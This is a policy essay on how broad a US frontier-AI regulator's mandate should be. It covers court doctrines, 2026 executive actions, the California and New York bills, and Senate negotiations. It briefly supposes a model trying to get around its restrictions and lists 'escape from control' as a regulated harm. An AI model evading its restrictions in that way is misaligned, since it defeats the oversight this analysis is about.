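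A lack of punishment also doesn't mean that these controls are failing. Congress rarely cuts an agency's budget as punishment, but that could be because the agency ignores Congress or because it is careful not to provoke it. Epstein and O'Halloran explain that the two situations look the same from outside, so counting hearings or budget cuts reveals little about who is in control.

The reply is weaker on how legislators learn that something is wrong. They seldom have time to monitor agencies themselves, so they rely on complaints from people affected by the agency's decisions, which political scientists call "fire alarms". Developers would complain quickly and expertly if an AI office were too strict, but if it were too lenient, the people at risk might not find out until an accident. A body that relied on complaints would therefore tend to become lenient, whether its mandate was broad or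 narrow. Whistleblower protection and public incident reports would help correct this by giving outsiders some of the information that developers already have.

Controls also use up the agency's time, and an office with 100 testers that has to consult, report and hear appeals on every decision may have little left for testing. It might be better to make the office publish a yearly plan naming the dangers it will work on, the tests it will run and the results that would lead it to act. Congress could then judge the office against the plan, much as it would against a list in the law, and the office could add a new danger the following year, or sooner if it explained why. This would deal with fuzzy missions quite well, but the office could fill its plan with tests that are easy to pass. Congress would therefore also need outside experts, with access to the same models, to check whether the tests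 for misalignment measure anything useful.

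## How do US courts treat broad mandates?

Courts, like Congress, control agencies. A company that objects to an agency's order can sue, and a judge may strike down the law behind the order or decide that the law does not authorize it. The Supreme Court has almost never struck down a law for being too vague about an agency's task, but it has repeatedly refused to read vague words as granting very large powers. A clause that let an AI office act on any "serious risk to public safety" would therefore probably survive in court, but courts might strike down some of the orders based on it.

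### How vague a law can be

The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which may not give it to anyone else. Congress can still leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a test that dates from 1928. The law has to make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls this doctrine "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has used it to strike down only two laws, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum without specifying when or why he should do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy.

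The latest challenge concerned a 1996 law that makes telecommunications companies subsidise service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The law sets no rate and requires only that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collect a "sufficient" amount. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC charged companies 25.2 percent of their expected relevant revenue. The non-profit Consumers' Research sued, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax. An appeals court ruled the scheme unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

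Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people should not order 500 pizzas. The law also specifies who should benefit, and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used. The challengers argued that by describing the service as "evolving", the law let the FCC redefine its own job. Kagan replied that a law guaranteeing everyone a landline would have become obsolete, and that Congress's criteria still applied to any new services the FCC chose.

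That reasoning should reassure supporters of a broad AI mandate. The majority also cited with approval older rulings that upheld air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" and broadcasting rules in the "public interest". "Serious risk to public safety" is no vaguer than either phrase. But judges interpret such phrases in the context of the whole law, and they expect more guidance if an agency's decisions will affect the entire economy. The clause would be more likely to survive a legal challenge in a law that covers a few frontier developers than in one that covers every business using software.

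Consumers' Research also objected that a private company works out the charges. The Supreme Court rejected this objection because the FCC makes the final decision and the company only advises it. The ruling matters for the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed outside verifiers would judge the largest developers. That arrangement would be easier to defend if the Commerce Department could overrule a verifier.

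### Large powers need clear words

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court first used that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually based them on how cleanly a plant could run, but in 2015 it decided that the best system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sunlight. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly given the EPA that power.

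The Court has rejected similar claims based on other laws:

| Case | Words in the law | What the government wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Shift the country's electricity away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | Cancel $430 billion of student debt |
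| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "regulate … importation" | Impose tariffs of any size on any country |

The tariff case concerned a 1977 law that lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs, which at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. The law gives the president nine powers, including powers to block, regulate and prohibit transactions, but no power to tax.

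Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes a sharp split among the six over how to reach that result. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. The doctrine may still have a majority in domestic cases, because the three dissenters, who wanted an exception for foreign affairs, had all joined the *West Virginia* ruling.

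An AI office would probably describe much of its work as national security, which could help it with some justices. In the FCC case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to national security, where Congress usually means to give the president flexibility. But in the tariff case, Roberts refused to make an exception for emergencies and repeated an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". It is hard to predict which view would prevail if the office halted an American company's product because foreign hackers could use it.

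The 1977 law is a useful comparison because it covers about as broad a range of hazards as a law can. Almost any foreign danger could be an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The government lost because it claimed a power that was not among the nine, not because the law's hazard scope was too broad. The Court also decided the coal and student debt cases mainly on what officials wanted to do. The vaccine case was the only one decided on the hazard. The majority thought OSHA's law covered the dangers of work, while people could catch Covid anywhere.

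A clear list of powers therefore matters more to drafters than a list of dangers. If a law said only that the office may "address" serious risks to public safety, a judge might allow it to order tests but not to create a national licensing system. If the law said that the office may refuse a licence for a frontier model, that power would be clear even if the law listed no dangers. The vaccine case suggests that an office that used "public safety" to prevent job losses could still lose in court, because a judge could decide that unemployment is a different kind of problem.

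A new office should also have an easier time in court because a new AI law would have no history of disuse. Roberts counted it against the tariffs that no president had used the 1977 law to impose them in almost fifty years. But if the office left one of its vaguer powers unused for decades, a future court might take that as evidence that the power never existed.

### Who decides what the words mean

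For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable. This rule was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a federal requirement that some herring boats carry observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The law did not clearly say that herring crews had to pay. The Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. An agency's reasoning may still persuade them, but they don't have to accept it.

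Suppose an AI office ordered changes to a chatbot that had drawn hundreds of users into delusions. The developer could argue that "public safety" covers explosions and epidemics but not mental health. Before 2024 the office would have won if its reading was reasonable, but now it would have to convince the judge that its reading was the best one.

Congress can avoid much of this by expressly leaving the decision to the agency. Warner's bill does so by having a board decide which tasks pose a serious risk. A judge would then check that the board had stayed within its limits and given good reasons, without deciding again which tasks are dangerous. *Loper Bright* also leaves in place the deference judges usually give to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

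The change could sometimes help people who want stricter oversight. Judge Coffin's 1969 ruling on warm water rested partly on the Atomic Energy Commission's long-held, narrow reading of its safety duty. A judge today would be freer to reject such a reading, although evidence of what Congress intended might still lead to the same result.

Judges can also uphold a broad law by narrowing it. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limits on agencies, points out that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's powers narrowly. The challengers said the agency only had to consider Congress's criteria, but Kagan held that it had to meet every one, which made the law easier to uphold. A court could likewise narrow "serious risk to public safety" to mean, for example, a risk of many deaths, which would leave the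 office's mandate in place but reduce the range of hazards it covers.

### Whether the body can be independent

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to oversee AI. Congress has traditionally protected agencies' independence by letting the president remove their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging any wrongdoing, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

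The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president needs no cause to remove officials who exercise executive power. The FTC exercises such power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. An AI office that issued licences or fines would almost certainly exercise it too, so the president could dismiss its head for blocking a model or for refusing to block one.

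The rule might not apply to two kinds of body. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's unusual history, which no AI office could share. *Slaughter* also left some room for bodies that only investigate and inform, so an AI body modelled on the NTSB might keep its independence if it gave up the power to stop anything.

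Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence over an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before it can act. If a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. The Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A president who wanted no AI oversight could fire members until too few remained to hold a vote.

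*Slaughter* makes a broad mandate riskier for legislators. In the delegation model, they can no longer choose an agency whose aims will stay close to theirs, because its aims may change with every election. Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried that presidents will now control the open-ended powers Congress gave to independent agencies. Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to take such a power back, since a president would probably veto the attempt. The majority answered that voters will at least know whom to blame. This improves accountability, but it does little about a danger that becomes visible only after the president has left office.

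### Acting without an AI law

Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills by the summer of 2026. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to new models up to thirty days before release. The order called the framework voluntary and said that it created no licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without statutory support, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him.

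On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent cause was a message from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The government had not run a formal test or agreed in advance what would make a model too dangerous. The models returned on 1 July, so a court had little time to examine the legal argument.

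That argument looks weak. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department has said that "potential access" does not count, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The department could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

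OpenAI also limited a release in late June 2026. Under pressure from the administration, it first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, likewise concludes that the government now runs a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order says.

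A developer under this system cannot look up which tests its model has to pass, how long a review may last or how to appeal, though the government may have been right to worry about these models. By contrast, even the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the bill's harshest power, would need a written finding and expire after a set number of days.

### Two rulings on Anthropic

A separate dispute shows how broadly a security law can be applied. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

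The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The decisions do not formally conflict, because the laws differ. But the company's conduct was the same in both cases, so the outcome depended largely on which law the government used.

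The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court accepted the government's concern about Anthropic's ability to influence its own models. Every AI developer has that ability to some extent, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. The industry association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

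On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Even if the ruling stands, it is only partial evidence about AI oversight, because governments have always had more freedom to choose their own suppliers than to control what a company sells to the public.

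### Do the courts favour lists?

Listing specific dangers in the statute would make some orders easier to defend in court. If the law said "biological weapons", a judge reviewing an order against a model that helps people make them would have little to interpret. A list would also give a president less room to redirect the office towards a new target. But most of the major questions cases were about unclear powers, and Congress can state an office's powers clearly without listing dangers.

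The events of 2026 suggest the opposite worry that officials without a suitable law will stretch an unsuitable one. National security laws are the most tempting to stretch, since judges tend to give the executive more freedom in that area. This is a strong argument for having an AI law, but a weaker one for making it broad. The June order was mainly about cybersecurity, and a jailbreak of a powerful model is largely a cyber risk, which even a law limited to Romney's four threats would have covered.

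A mandate's breadth matters more once an AI law exists, because officials can keep using older powers unless the new law stops them. The FRONTIER Act would stop them only for the dangers in its definition. For any other danger, a president could still look for an export rule or procurement law that seemed to fit. A wider definition would bring more of those cases under the Act's findings and time limits.

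## Is a threat-specific mandate easier to enact?

A mandate that would survive in court still has to pass a legislature. Supporters of a mandate limited to a short list of security threats argue that it is the easiest kind to pass. Hardly any legislator wants AI to help people make bioweapons, while the parties disagree about bias and disinformation. A company can also estimate the cost of testing for four dangers, but not the cost of answering to an agency that may act on anything. Romney's group clearly reasoned this way in 2024.

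Legislators have tried several designs since then, and closed lists have had some success in the states. But the bills also differed in what they required of companies, and those requirements seem to have mattered more to the people who signed or blocked them.

### California's two bills

The closest comparison is between two California bills written by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 listed three kinds of critical harm and added a residual clause for other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, while SB 53 has a closed list. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also had a closed list, in June 2025.

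| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Crimes by a model acting largely alone | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same as SB 1047 |
| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure | By a model without meaningful human oversight | Only if it is such a crime |
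| Escape from control | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Residual clause | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or, for most items, $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation; 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |

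SB 53 dropped the residual clause and most of the crimes from the old list, but it added escape from control. The FRONTIER Act later borrowed most of SB 53's definition.

The duties changed much more than the hazards between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to meet these duties led to deaths or serious damage. SB 53, which gives no official the power to stop a release, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

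Newsom's veto message objected to the scope of the technology SB 1047 regulated and did not ask for a shorter list of harms. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it applied strict rules to large models even in harmless uses. The message may leave out some of his reasons, and he was under heavy pressure from technology companies, but many of their objections were also about things other than the list of harms. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove provisions allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year.

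Companies probably found the residual clause and the liability more objectionable in combination. Under SB 1047, a court could have held a developer responsible for a type of harm the law didn't list, whereas a residual clause in SB 53 would mostly have meant a longer safety framework. Wiener might therefore have been able to keep the clause in the second bill without losing much political support, but this is uncertain because he changed the list, the duties and the penalties at once. California's legislature had also passed the broader bill comfortably, and a different governor might have signed it.

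### New York's amendments

A closed list of threats did not make the RAISE Act easy to enact. Governor Kathy Hochul waited six months and signed it in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments largely replaced its text with that of California's law. They removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and cut the largest fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also created an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which California had not done.

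The New York bargain was therefore mostly about powers and penalties. It shortened the list of crimes, but adopting California's definition also added escape from control and lowered the required number of victims from 100 to just over 50.

Some of the industry opposed the bill despite its closed list. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, as the first politician it would try to defeat. Its backers had more than $100 million to spend and wanted a single federal policy instead of state laws.

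### The Senate talks of September 2026

In Congress, the best evidence that a short list of threats is easier to enact is the bipartisan group working on one. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Cruz described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a shorter list than even Romney's. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that her sources thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. That week, Chris Lehane of OpenAI urged Congress to act with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

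A focus on security threats also appeals to Democrats who want strong rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had argued in July that the national laboratories and government experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security must lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic News* (2026). But she was not part of the Cruz talks. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, published the day after her first story, that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go.

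The bill covered a narrow set of hazards but apparently gave the government broad powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some models, subject to a challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that companies work with government experts. None of the reports mentions a disagreement over which hazards to cover, but the senators had published no text, so there may have been one.

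The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," and he and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November elections.

### Warner's pared-down bill

Later that day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier models would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent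 threat to national security.

Warner called the request "as pared down as possible". He had left jobs, liability for AI agents and some national security questions for later, because he thought Congress might never get to them if it failed on safety. He had cut subjects from the request but not powers, and it was considerably stricter than his July bill, which offered companies security guidance they could ignore and asked for access 21 days before release.

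Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This is consistent with his own draft, which would let companies take the government to court. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. His reported objections give no reason to think that a shorter list of dangers would have won him over.

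The same afternoon, the White House released a voluntary accord that President Trump had signed with technology executives. It stated that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", listed steps for companies to take, and said it might make sense to turn these into law "over time". Asked why people should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing record share sales would put safety ahead of profit.

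The accord gave reluctant legislators a reason to wait. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating. Two weeks earlier he had said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and claimed that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. A sponsor can do little to win over people who hold this view by reducing the number of threats a bill covers, because they object to any new rule.

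### Narrow bills that failed, and a few that didn't

Two single-subject Republican bills also failed that month. On 16 September John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for an AI "kill switch" bill, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation. On 30 September Cruz blocked a bill by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

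These failures are weaker evidence than they look because a single senator's objection blocks unanimous consent, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) explains. A bill with 99 supporters would fail in the same way as a bill with one. The failures show that a narrow bill can meet determined opposition, but not how it would do in an ordinary vote.

Congress has passed a narrow AI law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Another single-subject bill, the U.S. Senate's *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), aims to protect children and got out of committee in May 2026.

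Both bills support the general claim that a narrow measure is easier to pass, but they address harms to people voters can easily picture, often children, rather than the usual security threats. The Take It Down Act also gave a specific job to an existing agency, so it offers little evidence about whether Congress would create a new overseer for frontier models.

### Preemption and the price of a short list

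Disputes over state laws have probably hindered federal AI bills more than disputes over hazards have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort after rejecting a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz. She feared that the ban would leave children and musicians unprotected.

The same problem hurt Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state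 laws* (2026). In September, Cantwell said she would oppose preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

A short list of threats can make this dispute harder to settle. Suppose a federal law covers only weapons and cyberattacks but blocks state laws on all AI risks. A state worried about chatbots would lose its own protections without gaining federal ones. Sponsors who want a short list can avoid this by limiting preemption to the threats on it, but companies would then still face different state rules on everything else. Avoiding those rules is one of the main reasons companies want a federal law. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption is an attempt at such a compromise.

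Its sponsors have also emphasized the small number of companies the bill covers more than the small number of dangers. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, called it a "targeted approach" because it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A narrow technology scope may be a better selling point than a narrow threat scope, since it reassures thousands of small firms and doesn't require anyone to call some dangers unimportant.

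### The allies a list leaves out

Leaving dangers out of a bill can lose votes as well as win them. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. She objected partly because it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. The bill's residual clause would not have satisfied her, because it covered only harms as severe as the listed ones.

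In an invented example, a weapons-only bill has 57 votes in the Senate and needs 60. Adding protection for children who use chatbots gains five senators and loses one, so the longer bill passes with 61. Adding provisions on discrimination as well gains three more but loses six, and the bill fails with 58. Sponsors have to find out which additions gain more votes than they lose, because the shortest bill isn't always the easiest to pass.

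Legislators can also put each subject in a separate bill. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced a package in July 2026 that included a bill on AI-generated child abuse material and plans for another on risks to the financial system. This lets a senator support one measure without accepting the rest. But groups that care about the later bills may not help with the first one, especially if they doubt Congress will pass more than one AI law. Cruz had already cancelled a planned committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

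### What the polls asked

Polls have found wide support for regulating AI, but legislators can learn little from them about how many dangers to cover. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll which found that 91 percent of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74 percent do not trust the leaders of AI companies. "Guardrails" can mean anything from a voluntary promise to a licence, so Warner and Johnson could both claim the support of that 91 percent.

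*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that in exit polls for the 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a rising electricity bill would have given the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI.

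The wording of a poll can reverse its result. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047, telling them that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. In that poll, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll that described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups and the possible loss of jobs. Given that description, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

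The second description was misleading, because SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few small start-ups could afford that. But it suggests that opponents of a bill expect voters to dislike a general AI regulator, a fear that a short list is supposed to calm. Neither poll compared a list with a general standard while keeping the rest of the question the same.

### The Congress of January 2027

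Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them liable for the risks they create. He would set "enforceable guardrails today" while developing a longer-term framework. These guardrails could target a list of threats while Congress works on something broader, although Van Hollen has not said which dangers they would cover.

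He was replying to a letter that the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) published on 19 November. In it, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan", including outside evaluation and action on national security problems "like cyber and biorisk". He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. Hickenlooper began his description of the public's worries about AI with young people's jobs, energy bills and farmers' water. A bill that dealt only with weapons would leave out most of the worries he thinks voters have, even though weapons and hacking are among the first things he wants the Senate to act on.

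Before the election, Touchberry (2026) observed in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally want heavier regulation, but that legislators disagree widely within both parties. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Thom Tillis, a Republican who is retiring, prefers standards that the industry develops first and Congress may later write into law.

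Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 senators agreed on a bill, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. A list limited to security threats might win over some of those Republicans. But Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans most willing to regulate, has called for compulsory testing on national security grounds while sponsoring a bill whose list of threats also includes damage to jobs and civil liberties.

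## Do narrow bodies grow into broad ones?

If only a short list of threats can pass, supporters of a broad mandate could accept it now and try to widen it later. By then the body would have expert staff, contacts inside the companies and perhaps some successes, so adding another danger to its mandate might be easier than founding a new body. Some regulators have grown this way. American drug regulation began in 1906 with a law that was mostly about honest labels. Today a company cannot sell a new medicine until officials agree that it is safe and effective, but that requirement came only after 56 years and two disasters. By contrast, Britain and the United States have so far narrowed the stated concerns of the AI institutes they founded in 2023, and neither has given its institute power over companies.

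### Who argues for starting small

Few AI safety advocates have publicly defended a narrow body as a deliberate first stage. MIRI called Romney's framework a first step, but it wanted its fifth item in the law from the start. Senator Warner came closer with his pared-down bill of September 2026, which left jobs and liability for later, but it was a compromise about which subjects to address first, not a plan for one body to grow.

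The silence may be partly tactical, since an advocate who announces that four threats are only the beginning gives companies a good reason to oppose a body that covers even those four. But silence is also risky. Legislators who vote for a body limited to weapons have not agreed to anything more, and they may turn against it if it expands in ways they never expected, as many Republicans did with the US cybersecurity agency.

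ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent AI more intelligent than humans, asks for a broad regulator at once. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a law that would turn the American testing institute into an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce. Developers would need a licence to train any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US bills. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, as would large data centres. The licences are meant to enforce a general standard, that models pose no risk to the public or to national security. The agency would also enforce bans on four kinds of AI, including systems that surpass human intelligence and systems that improve other AI systems, even below the computation threshold. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

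The brief doesn't discuss starting smaller, but its premise implies an objection to it. ControlAI believes that AI could cause human extinction, and a body that grows only after a disaster is little use if the first disaster is that large. However, ControlAI's proposal asks Congress to convert a small institute that already existed, so it depends on someone having founded a narrow body first.

### What makes a mandate grow

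Expert staff are one cause of growth. An engineer who tests models for hacking skill may notice a model trying to get around its restrictions, and can then tell legislators about a danger they had not considered. Another cause is wording in the law that officials can stretch to cover something new. Crises also lead to growth by making legislators act on proposals they had been ignoring. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Subramanyam pressed for his containment language and for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, Kelley reported.

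James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) that the form such changes take depends on how easily opponents can block new rules and how much freedom officials have in applying the old ones.

| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block new rules | Layering: legislators add new rules beside the old ones | Drift: the rules stay the same while the world changes around them |
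| Opponents cannot easily block new rules | Displacement: new rules replace the old ones | Conversion: officials put the old rules to new uses |

A federal AI office with a closed list belongs in the top left. Opponents have many chances to block a bill in Congress, and the list leaves officials little room for interpretation, so the office would most likely grow by layering, with dangers added one at a time. The present AI institutes are closer to the bottom right. Neither operates under a law that fixes its hazards, so a minister can widen or narrow its work with a speech. The theory predicts the form that change will take, but not whether a mandate will end up broader.

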